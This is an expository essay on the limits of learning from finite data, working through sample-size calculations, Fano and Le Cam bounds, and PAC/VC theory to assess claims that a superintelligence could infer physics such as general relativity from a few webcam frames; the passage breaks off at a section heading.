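# Limits of learning from finite data: sample complexity, no-free-lunch results and the claim of rapid convergence

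## The claim that a capable learner could settle empirical questions quickly

Researchers in information theory, statistics, computational learning theory and the philosophy of induction all study the limits of learning from finite data. They ask how many observations a learner needs before its conclusions can be trusted, and what it must assume for any number of observations to be enough. A learner here means any person, program or method that turns observations into predictions or beliefs. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated reliability. Much of what mathematicians have proved about sample complexity holds for every learner, however capable, so these results come up in arguments about whether an AI system far more capable than people could work out how the world works from little data and in little time.

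Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (May 2008), a short story with a moral, is a much-discussed statement of the optimistic view. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a grid of about 4.2 million bits. People on Earth, whose average IQ is 140, have ten years to study each grid before the next arrives. Their scientists infer much of the physics of the senders' world from the first few grids. The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings who run our universe as a simulation, and humanity outwits them in three of their days, or half a billion years on Earth.

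The senders in the story represent humans, and the people represent an AI. Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) with only a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that Newton's mechanics might still rank above it.

### Four claims about fast learning

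Four claims are easily confused here: that a better learner needs less data than people do, that it would think of the right hypothesis early, that it would confirm that hypothesis early, and that it would do so for all empirical questions. Someone can accept any of these and reject the ones after it, and writers on the subject differ in how many they accept.

The claim that a better learner needs less data has the most support from named authors. Yudkowsky holds that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes that things much smarter than humans could learn "from less evidence than humans require". He accepts that there is an upper bound on what anyone can learn from data, but objects that people infer from this that the bound is near human performance. He is right that this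 inference is invalid. But a story cannot show how far above human performance the bound lies, because its author invented the aliens' physics and decided that the scientists would guess it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a more recent, conditional version of the claim. It argues that once AI systems become superhuman at AI research, they could design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples of a task than a person does. Forethought says that current systems need much more data than people to learn a new skill, and it expects data shortages to slow progress without stopping it. The claim is therefore about learners that do not exist yet, and about how much data they would need rather than how long they would take to get it. *AGI Ruin* moves within a few lines from needing less evidence to events happening faster than people can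 react, but a trial that needs only twenty patients can still take a year.

The sentence about the apple is part of the claim that the learner would think of the right hypothesis early. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who disputes the apple example at length, notes that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equation without having deduced it. Listing a hypothesis is easy, so the claim is interesting only if the learner gives the hypothesis enough probability to be worth testing. Yudkowsky gives no figure. titotal reads him as meaning a fairly high probability but admits that weaker readings are possible. The summary of the story in LessWrong's 2008 post rerun uses the stronger verb "deduce", but for much simpler physics, comparable to Galileo's finding that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate.

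The fullest case for early confirmation is *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers tested it on new data at the solar eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell before the eclipse that the theory was right, because it accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for people prone to hindsight and cheating.

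Mercury shows that old data can take the place of a new test, but it is a poor example of learning from little data, because astronomers needed telescopes and a very long run of precise measurements to find the drift at all. *That Alien Message* also supports early confirmation less than its moral suggests. Two rival theories remain for ten years after the first grid, until the first 128 bits of the second grid decide between them. The third grid then forces a major revision of the winning theory's equations. The scientists in the story also show brilliant students only the first 32 rows of a grid and check whether the students' models predict the other 224, so they evidently do not trust a fit to data that the theorist has already seen.

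The claim that a capable learner could quickly settle *all* empirical questions is stated mostly by its critics. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his site The Technium, Kevin Kelly attributes to the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil the view that expanding intelligence would quickly solve "all technical problems", though the wording is his paraphrase. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects as extreme the idea that superior intelligence would solve every scientific task "almost immediately". *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) calls practically unbounded power an assumption that people often make implicitly, and *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) calls it a common fantasy. None of the last three works names anyone who holds the view it describes.

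Heninger and Johnson identify a precursor to this claim. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence to which the past and future would be equally plain. But Laplace assumed that this intelligence already knew all the forces of nature and the position of every body, which a learner has to find out.

Yudkowsky's own texts do not make the universal claim, so refuting it does not refute him. The story acknowledges that an observation gives a learner no information about a quantity uncorrelated with it, and the book's supplement says that even a civilization of brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results. titotal, for his part, thinks that an AI given the same experiments could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did.

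### What it means to settle a question

Testing these claims requires a definition of what counts as an answer. From here on, a learner settles a question when it reaches an answer whose error is at most a stated tolerance, ε (epsilon), with a probability of failure of at most δ (delta), and is justified in stopping.

Take an everyday question: does this drug lower blood pressure by at least 5 points? Researchers assign patients by lot to the drug or to a dummy pill and compare the average change in the two groups. Suppose that individual changes scatter around the group average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The researchers want the measured difference between the groups to fall within 2 points of the true one (ε = 2) in 95% of such trials (δ = 0.05). Each group then needs about

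n = 2 × (1.96 × 10 / 2)² ≈ 193 patients,

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the true value that takes in 95% of outcomes. Halving the tolerance to 1 point quadruples the requirement, to 769 per group. Greater reliability is cheaper: cutting δ from 5% to 1% at the original tolerance raises the number only to about 332.

Whether 193 patients per group are enough to answer the yes-or-no question depends on the size of the drug's effect. If the measured drop is 9 points, the true effect is very probably at least 7 and the answer is yes. If the measured drop is 5.5, the researchers know the effect to within 2 points but still cannot tell whether it is above or below 5. To tell, they would need to measure it to within half a point, which takes more than 3,000 patients per group. If the true effect were exactly 5, no number of patients would be enough. Interpreting the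 results more skillfully would not reduce the number of patients needed, but a better design might, for instance one that reduces the scatter by giving each patient the drug and the dummy pill in turn.

Settling a question, unlike guessing well, requires having grounds to stop investigating it. Someone who bets on the first day of a drug trial that the drug works may be right, but has no grounds for ending the trial.

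A learner can sometimes act without settling an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest taking one's ten best guesses and building a device that works whichever of them is true. They say the designers of the GPS satellites, for example, provided one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. This approach gives a capable planner a real advantage in acting under uncertainty, but it does not settle which guess is true.

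### Hypotheses, priors and Bayes's rule

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of possible answers or rules it considers. For the drug, the class might contain every average effect from a rise of 10 points to a drop of 30. A learner that considers only these averages will never discover that the drug helps women and harms men, whatever data it sees. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, describes learning as selecting the best hypothesis from such a set.

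A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability before it sees the data, called the prior, and revises it by Bayes's rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The left side is the probability of hypothesis H given the data D. On the right, P(H) is the prior, P(D | H) is the probability of the data if H is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses.

Suppose that one in ten drugs of this type works, meaning that it lowers pressure by 5 points or more, and that a trial passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that do not. Of 1,000 such drugs, 100 work, and 80 of those pass. The other 900 do not work, but 45 of them pass. A drug that has passed therefore works with probability 80/125, or 64%. Each pass multiplies the odds that a drug works by 16 (80% divided by 5%), so a second pass raises the probability to about 97%.

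If the prior is instead one in a thousand, which is closer to the case of a bold theory that somebody has merely thought of, the first success raises the probability to 1.6%, the second to 20%, the third to 80% and the fourth to 98.5%. After the first success, the hypothesis may well deserve direct consideration, but it is still almost certainly false. An observation that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true multiplies the odds by one, so any number of such observations leaves the probability unchanged.

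The same arithmetic shows that one learner can be faster than another without interpreting the evidence any better, simply because its prior gives the truth a higher probability. A learner that starts by giving the correct hypothesis a probability of one in ten needs two successes to pass 95%, while one that starts at one in a thousand needs four.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data equally well. Even programs that never compute a prior have one. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of convolutional networks, long the standard programs for recognising images. They scan a picture through a small sliding window, so moving the whole picture a few pixels to the left makes little difference to the result, and the network does not have to learn this from examples. The essay treats inductive bias as built-in knowledge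 that must have come from a designer, evolution, earlier learning or some other source. When someone reports that a learner needed only a few observations, it is therefore fair to ask how many had gone into the learner beforehand.

The second success in the drug example counted as full additional evidence only because the trials were independent, meaning that their observations were drawn separately from one unchanging source. If both trials had used the same faulty blood pressure cuff, the second success would have added very little. Similarly, a hundred readings from one patient provide less evidence than one reading from each of a hundred patients. Successive frames of one video are more like repeated readings from one patient than readings from different patients.

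### What learning uses

Learning depends on informative observations, assumptions, a choice of experiment, computing and elapsed time. A limit on any one of these can delay an answer even when the others are plentiful.

A learner can settle a question only with observations that bear on it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of a man who says that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence can tell the third sibling's sex from this. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the point to practical skills, arguing that greater sample efficiency does not help with a task for which the relevant data do not exist.

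Assumptions connect what the learner has seen with what it has not. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a response to an AI researcher who doubts that general intelligence exists, grants that a mind would do badly in a universe whose future bore no describable relation to its past. It argues that we do not live in such a universe. That seems right, but it means that fast learning depends on the world as well as on the learner.

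The choice of experiment matters because some kinds of data are misleading no matter how much researchers collect. If researchers compare people whose doctors prescribed a drug with people whose doctors did not, they are largely comparing the sick with the healthy, and adding a million more records of the same kind will not correct the error. Assigning the drug at random removes this error.

Computation can be the limit even when the data are complete. A map determines the shortest round trip through a set of cities, so more data would not help. But twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, which would take nearly two years to check at a billion per second, and checking the routes for thirty cities would take about 140 trillion years. There are better methods than checking every route, but somebody has to find them, and not every problem has one.

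The remaining limit is elapsed time. Kelly puts it at the centre of his case against instant discovery, and Amodei counts it among the limits on what intelligence can do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a good reasoner can avoid some of the waiting by rereading old data, running tests in parallel and looking for faster tests. In the drug trial, hundreds of patients can take the drug at once, so a large sample need not mean a longer wait. But if the drug takes twelve weeks to act, the trial takes twelve weeks. A clever researcher might find a change in the blood after two days that predicts the later blood pressure, which would make subsequent trials short. But someone first has to check the early sign against the pressure at twelve weeks, and unless older records contain both, that takes one full-length trial.

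## How much an observation can tell

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky acknowledges a limit on how fast anyone can learn. One more bit of data "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses", or, as he corrects himself, half of the remaining probability. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict a 1 and the others predict a 0. A 1 then arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p of the probability, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected elimination is 2p(1 − p), which has a maximum of one half when p is one half. A single bit can eliminate much more by luck. If hypotheses with a total probability of one in a thousand predict a 1 and a 1 arrives, it eliminates 99.9% of the probability, but the chance of that happening is only one in a thousand.

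Identifying one of 2^K equally likely hypotheses takes at least K bits. There are only 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits, so a learner that sees n bits can give at most 2ⁿ different answers. Its chance of naming the true hypothesis is therefore at most 2ⁿ / 2^K. With a million hypotheses (about 2²⁰) and ten bits of data, even a perfect learner is right only about one time in a thousand.

For the falling apple, this limit looks very generous. In the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), titotal's critique of the story, one reader recalls Yudkowsky's estimate that the shortest program stating the laws of physics would be only about 500 bits long. Another guesses that general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte, and that an ideal reasoner would need less than a couple of megabytes of images. One frame from a modest webcam, at 640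 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, has 7.4 million bits, almost 15,000 times 500.

But the learner needs 500 bits about the laws of physics, and most of the bits in a picture are about other things or repeat one another. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version. titotal notes that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than a Game Boy camera. titotal also expects the value of further frames of the same fall to diminish quickly. Once the learner is confident that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

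### Bits about the question

Mutual information measures the useful part of the data. It is the average amount by which data Y reduce a learner's uncertainty about an unknown V:

I(V; Y) = H(V) − H(V | Y)

H(V), the entropy of V, is the uncertainty in bits before the data arrive, and H(V | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For M equally likely hypotheses the entropy is log₂ M, so 1,024 hypotheses amount to 10 bits. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, it is

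H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 bit at even odds and 0.29 bits when the learner is 95% sure.

When a yes-or-no question has even odds, each answer from a witness is one raw bit, but a witness who is right 90% of the time gives only 0.53 bits of information about the truth per answer. A witness who is right 51% of the time gives 0.00029 bits. Yudkowsky writes, correctly, that any bit with the tiniest correlation to some part of the world gives information about it, but for weak signals the amount falls with the square of the correlation. A signal half as strong gives a quarter of the information, which is why weak effects take such large samples to detect.

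Better reasoning cannot raise the mutual information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, set out the relevant theorem, the data-processing inequality:

I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y)

Here V̂ is the learner's answer. The inequality holds whenever the answer depends on the unknown only through the data, however the learner computes it. Analysis can lose information about V, and people presumably lose a great deal of it, but analysis cannot create any. Background knowledge from older observations counts as part of Y, and any other background knowledge belongs in the prior, where it lowers the learner's initial uncertainty.

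Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a probability of error. For M equally likely hypotheses,

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(V; V̂) + 1) / log₂ M.

Scarlett and Cevher explain Fano's inequality by imagining someone who sees the learner's answer and wants to find the truth. This person first asks whether the answer is right, which resolves at most one bit of uncertainty. If it is wrong, they must also search the other M − 1 hypotheses, which takes at most another log₂ M bits. A learner that is seldom wrong must therefore have removed nearly all of the uncertainty.

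Suppose that one of 1,024 blood samples is infected and that a laboratory can mix drops from any of them and test the mixture. The identity of the infected sample has 10 bits of entropy, and finding it with an error probability of at most 5% requires at least 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 bits of information. If the test is always correct, the laboratory can find the sample in ten tests by repeatedly testing half of the remaining samples. If the test gives the wrong reading 11% of the time, each result provides at most half a bit, so the laboratory needs at least 17 tests to meet the 5% standard. Scarlett and Cevher show that the total information is at most the sum of what each observation provides, even when the laboratory chooses each mixture based on earlier results. A well-chosen mixture provides closer to half a bit per test, while a mixture of all 1,024 samples provides no information.

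A learner needs less information if an approximate answer is enough. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends Fano's inequality to answers within a stated distance of the truth. In effect, the calculation divides the number of hypotheses by the number that fit inside the tolerance. If the 1,024 hypotheses are marks on a scale and the learner only has to name the right block of 32 marks, it must distinguish 32 blocks, which takes 5 bits instead of 10.

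### Why a thousand respondents are enough

With a noiseless instrument, each further bit could halve the tolerance. Most empirical questions are less favourable, because they concern averages that the learner sees only through scatter. If single observations scatter with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent ones scatters with a standard deviation of

standard error = σ / √n.

This is because independent errors partly cancel. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of n observations is n times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the mean is σ²/n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many observations, as it did in the drug trial.

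In a poll on a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who would answer yes, so σ is never more than 0.5. With 1,000 random respondents, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, and 95% of such polls are within 3.1 points of the true share. Getting within a tenth of a point with the same reliability would take about 960,000 respondents.

The size of a country barely affects a poll's margin of error. Each respondent is a random draw from the same mix of opinions, so the spread of poll results depends on that mix and the number of respondents. Population size matters only when the poll reaches a sizeable share of the population, because fewer people's opinions then remain unknown. The correction multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the population size and n is the sample size. For 1,000 respondents, the margin is 2.9 points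 in a town of 10,000, and 3.1 points both in a country of 400,000 and in one of 340 million. These margins assume random selection, since a larger sample does not correct for biased selection.

A pollster who finds 52% support among 1,000 respondents will report a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%. The 95% means that if pollsters repeated the poll many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing that share. Calculating that probability also requires a prior. For example, if someone flips a coin from their pocket 100 times and gets 62 heads, the interval runs from about 52% to 72%, which excludes 50%. But that result is at most about 18 times as likely with a biased coin as with a fair one, and far fewer than one in 18 coins are biased,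 so the coin is very probably fair.

### Telling two coins apart

Suppose that a learner must find out whether a coin lands heads with a chance of 0.50 or 0.51, and that it may be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case. It can flip the coin n times and answer 0.51 if the share of heads is above 0.505. This cut-off is 0.005 away from both candidates. For a 5% error either way it must be 1.645 standard errors from each, and one standard error is about 0.5/√n, so

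n = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.005)² ≈ 27,000 flips.

If the candidates are 0.50 and 0.505, the number is about 108,000.

A more intelligent reading of the flips would not reduce the number needed. The flips are independent, so their order doesn't matter and the count of heads contains all the evidence. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no rule with the same false-alarm rate misses the biased coin less often than a cut-off on the number of heads. But a learner that may stop early when the flips are lopsided can use fewer on average.

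Information theory gives a cruder answer of the same order. Because the coin is nearly fair, each flip yields almost one bit of raw data but only about 0.00007 bits of information about which coin it is. To identify which of two equally likely coins it has with a 5% chance of error, the learner needs 1 − H₂(0.05) = 0.71 bits, and therefore at least 9,900 flips. The true number is higher because later flips partly repeat what earlier ones showed, and this calculation ignores the overlap.

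A better prior reduces the number of flips needed, as it did the number of drug trials. When the true chance is 0.51, each flip raises the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.51 by 0.0002 on average. A learner typically needs about 15,000 flips to reach odds of 20 to 1 if it starts at even odds, 50,000 if it starts at 1,000 to 1 against, and 3,500 if it starts at 10 to 1 in favour. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) derives a formula, accurate to within a constant factor, for the number of observations needed when the priors or error rates are unequal.

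A stricter standard of reliability requires more flips. The rule with the cut-off at 0.505 is reliable for the two candidates, but a coin whose true chance of heads is exactly 0.505 will get each answer about half the time. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (2025) studies methods that must, for any coin, give the same answer on fresh flips except with a small probability ρ. Telling a fair coin from one whose chance of heads is off by ε then takes a number of flips that grows at least as fast as 1/(ρε)². Making disagreement ten times rarer therefore raises this lower bound a hundredfold, whereas making ordinary errors ten times rarer takes comparatively few extra flips.

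### Limits on every possible method

Showing that no method could do better is harder than showing that one method works. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes that the first kind of result covers all estimators, including those nobody has invented. The statistician Lucien Le Cam's two-point argument proves such results by comparing just two possible distributions of the data.

The argument starts with two values of the unknown that are more than 2ε apart but would produce nearly the same data. No estimate can be within ε of both. So if some method came within ε of the truth in either world, its estimate would reveal which world the learner was in. When no test can tell the two worlds apart, no method can estimate that accurately. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) gives the limit on the test:

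average error ≥ ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two worlds, where an event can depend on the whole sample. It is 0 if the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can only guess, and 1 if the learner can always tell from the data which world is the true one.

The easiest way to bound TV for the coins is through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation for the true distribution over its rival. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives this as −½ ln(1 − b²) for a fair coin against one whose chance of heads is (1 + b)/2, or 0.0002 when that chance is 0.51. Divergences add up over independent flips, so Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(n × 0.0002 / 2) after n flips. After 1,000 flips TV is at most 0.32, so even the best method is wrong at least 34% of the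 time on average over the two coins. So no method can reliably estimate the chance of heads to within just under half a percentage point from 1,000 flips.

Le Cam also found a general rule for how many observations it takes to tell two distributions apart. Up to a constant factor, the number is one divided by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much the distributions differ (*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, 2026). For the two coins, the squared distance is about 0.0001, so the number of observations needed is about 10,000 times that constant.

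This measure also shows where the square-root law stops applying. Suppose a machine cuts rods to random lengths, all equally likely, up to a maximum of either 100 or 101 centimetres. About 300 rods are enough to tell which, because a single rod longer than 100 centimetres settles it, and halving the gap only doubles the number. In other problems, the required sample grows faster than it does for the coins. If a weak signal is positive or negative at random, it leaves the average unchanged and only slightly increases the scatter, so halving its strength multiplies the required sample by about 16. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) applies Le Cam's argument to weak signals in general and finds that the required sample depends on the first statistical moment (the average, the scatter and so on) in which the two candidates differ. When the unknown is a whole curve,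 the learner must also assume something about its smoothness. If the only assumption is a limit on the curve's overall steepness, the rate in *High-Dimensional Statistics* implies that halving the error takes eight times as much data.

### The falling apple

titotal's reply to the apple claim is an argument about the size of a signal. Under Newton's theory apples attract each other, yet a video of two falling apples shows them speeding up side by side without drawing together. Taken alone, titotal argues, this counts against the idea that masses attract. For two apples of 0.1 kg with their centres 0.5 m apart, the numbers are:

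force = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

acceleration = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² / 0.1 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s²

distance in ten seconds = ½ × 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ m

Each apple therefore moves 1.3 nanometres. titotal's essay gives an acceleration more than ten times too small, apparently because it uses the figure for the force without dividing it by the mass. As a result, it gives the distance as one ångström (0.1 nanometres), and the time the apples would take to meet in empty space as five days instead of about 30 hours. It also gives the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit as 38 arcseconds per century instead of 43. Even with these corrections, the webcam could not detect the attraction between the apples.

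Suppose that the apples could float undisturbed, and that the camera recorded one apple's final position with a random error of 0.1 mm, independent from trial to trial. The average evidence for attraction from one ten-second trial would be

½ × (1.3 × 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁴)² / ln 2 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits,

and the mutual information cannot be larger. Deciding with a 5% error either way would take about 60 billion trials, or 19,000 years of video. A learner that knew exactly how the apple started and used all 300 frames of each trial could get about 60 times as much evidence, if the errors in different frames were independent as well. It would still need some 320 years.

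Changing the experiment helps much more than analysing its data better. The distance the apples move grows with the square of the time, so if nothing disturbed them, one trial of 83 minutes would be as informative as the 60 billion short ones. But titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Averaging over many videos might not remove the effect of the air, because two apples side by side can change the airflow in a way that pushes them together every time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the eighteenth century using a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance (a rod that twists under a very slight force) and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A very capable learner might well think of Cavendish's experiment after seeing an apple fall, but it would still have to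 build the apparatus.

Besides the attraction between apples, a video could contain other evidence about gravity. The fall itself is easy to see, but titotal points out that a camera would record the same fall on an accelerating spaceship, or in a world where the ground simply pulls on everything. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the learner must suppose that an object outside the picture is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. One commenter finds this less far-fetched than titotal does, since any intelligent viewer will assume that the world continues beyond the frame. Others look for clues in the light, such as the spectrum of sunlight reflected from the apple. titotal answers that a webcam records only three intensities at each point, through filters whose frequencies the learner does not know, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers.

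The fall provides even less evidence for choosing between Newton and Einstein. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's prediction differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre drop. A learner that also has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same video could not detect a difference of that size even with a far better camera.

The story's defenders can accept all of this, because Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be under consideration. A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* argues that relativity also predicts a force law like Newton's, at least approximately, so observing one gives no reason to prefer Newton. If so, three frames leave the prior odds between the two theories unchanged. The commenter suggests that, for a mind as familiar with curved geometry as people are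 with flat space, relativity may be about as short to write down as Newton's law, or shorter. titotal replies that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. The commenter answers, in what seems a correct reply, that how easy a theory is to compute is separate from how simple it is to state.

titotal then gives some ground, conceding that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about electricity, magnetism and the speed of light. A learner with three pictures knows none of that. The commenter, for their part, declines to defend the three-frame claim and allows that it may be an overstatement.

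Another reader objects to counting only the length of the laws. A hypothesis that predicts pixels must also describe a camera, a planet and an apple, and this reader expects those details to take far more bits than the laws of physics do. An ideal reasoner might then prefer a hypothesis with more complicated laws if those laws made the rest of the description shorter.

If the weak reading of "under direct consideration" is right, titotal's calculations do not refute Yudkowsky's sentence, but they show how modest his claim then is. A learner that initially considers relativity a million times less likely than Newton's theory needs about 20 bits of evidence to consider them equally likely, and a webcam video of a falling apple provides almost none of that evidence.

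## How many examples are needed when the possible rules are limited

In the examples of the two coins and the two theories of gravity, the learner chose between only two hypotheses. A learner with an unfamiliar problem may face far more, such as all 2⁵⁰⁰ programs of 500 bits. Learning theorists have shown that the number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of hypotheses.

Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) laid much of the foundation for the framework now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In its standard form, an unchanging source produces independent cases, such as photographs, and each comes with a correct yes-or-no label, such as whether it shows a cat. The learner knows a set of possible rules, called the hypothesis class H, that contains the true rule. After seeing m labelled examples, the learner chooses a rule. The error of that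 rule is the probability that it mislabels the next case from the same source. The learner must achieve an error of at most ε ("approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), whatever the source is and whichever rule in H is true.

Valiant uses an urn of marbles to show why the learner needs some tolerance for error. If every marble is different, a small sample reveals little about the rest. If there are only ten kinds, in any proportions, then by his formula about 2,900 random draws are enough to give a 99% chance of finding kinds that together make up at least 99% of the marbles. The learner may miss rare kinds, but these seldom come up later.

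### A finite number of rules

Suppose that H is finite and that the learner picks any rule that fits all m examples. Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A particular bad rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it survives all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one bad rule survives is no greater than the sum of these probabilities over the class, |H| × e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

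m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) give this short proof in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. It needs no assumption about how common the different kinds of cases are.

Now let H contain every program of up to 1,000 bits that answers yes or no. There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them, or 2 × 10³⁰¹, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 694. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the learner needs at most (694 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 70,000 examples. For programs of up to 500 bits the bound is about 35,000, so doubling the maximum length roughly squares the number of programs but only doubles the bound.

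The number of examples needed grows with the length of the rule's description, so a learner needs far fewer examples than there are hypotheses. This is a substantial point in favour of fast learning. If a short program predicts some phenomenon, a modest number of independent examples is enough to find a program that predicts it nearly as well.

But the bound covers only the number of examples, not the computation needed to find a program that fits them. No physical computer could check 10³⁰¹ programs one by one, and some of them never finish running. The guarantee also covers only predictions about cases from the same source as the examples. For example, a program based on Newton's theory of gravity and one based on Einstein's would both accurately predict webcam videos of falling apples.

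The derivation also assumes that some rule in the class is perfect. Often none is, either because the labels are noisy or because the truth lies outside the class. The learner can then aim only to come within ε of the best rule in H, which theorists call agnostic learning. It can no longer discard a rule at the first mistake and has to estimate error rates instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the observed error rate of one rule is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Summing over the class gives

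m ≥ 2 × (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²,

or about 14 million examples for the 1,000-bit programs, 200 times as many as before. The result may still be poor. If the best program of that length is wrong 30% of the time, 14 million examples guarantee only an error of 31%. A larger class might contain a better rule but would require more data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe this as the trade-off between bias and complexity, and they point out that theory covers only one side of it. Theorems limit how far the learner falls short of the best rule in its class, but choosing a class that contains a good rule depends on what somebody already knows about the subject.

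### Infinitely many rules and the VC dimension

The logarithm of |H| is useless when H is infinite, as it is when the possible rules are ranges of heights, but infinite classes can still be easy to learn. Blumer and colleagues give the example of a man of "medium build", defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and being between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. On a chart of height against weight, this definition is a rectangle. Given only that the rule is some upright rectangle, a learner can draw the smallest one that contains all the men of medium build in its sample.

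That rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner can err only in the margin between them. Each edge of the true rectangle has a strip just inside it that contains a fraction ε/4 of all men. If the sample includes a man from each of the four strips, the learner's rectangle reaches into all of them and its error is at most ε. A sample of m men misses a given strip with probability (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, so (4/ε) × ln(4/δ) examples are enough. With ε and δ both at 1%, that is about 2,400 men, even though there are infinitely many possible rectangles.

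The general measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2. An interval can contain both of two points, neither, or either one alone, but with three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

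The VC dimension of half-planes (everything on one side of a straight line) is 3. A straight line can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be separated in all sixteen. If one point lies within the triangle or segment formed by others, no line can separate it from those others. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. In n-dimensional space, half-spaces have VC dimension n + 1.

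The VC dimension of a class of rules need not equal the number of adjustable quantities in each rule. A sine wave with a single adjustable frequency can label arbitrarily many suitably chosen points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. The class of all convex polygons also has infinite VC dimension. Blumer and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition and with unlimited computing, a class is learnable in Valiant's sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The class of all functions on an infinite set of cases has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable in this sense.

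When the VC dimension is d, any rule from the class that fits the data is good enough after

m = max( (4/ε) × log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) × log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For half-planes at 1% this is about 24,800. The formula is loose. For the rectangles, whose VC dimension is 4, it gives about 33,000 instead of 2,400. But it beats counting rules when the class is very large. Take rules that add up weighted answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and compare the total with a threshold. There are so many of these rules that the finite-class formula gives at least 35 million examples. Their VC dimension is at most 1,001, which gives about 8 million.

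### Fewer examples than any learner can manage with

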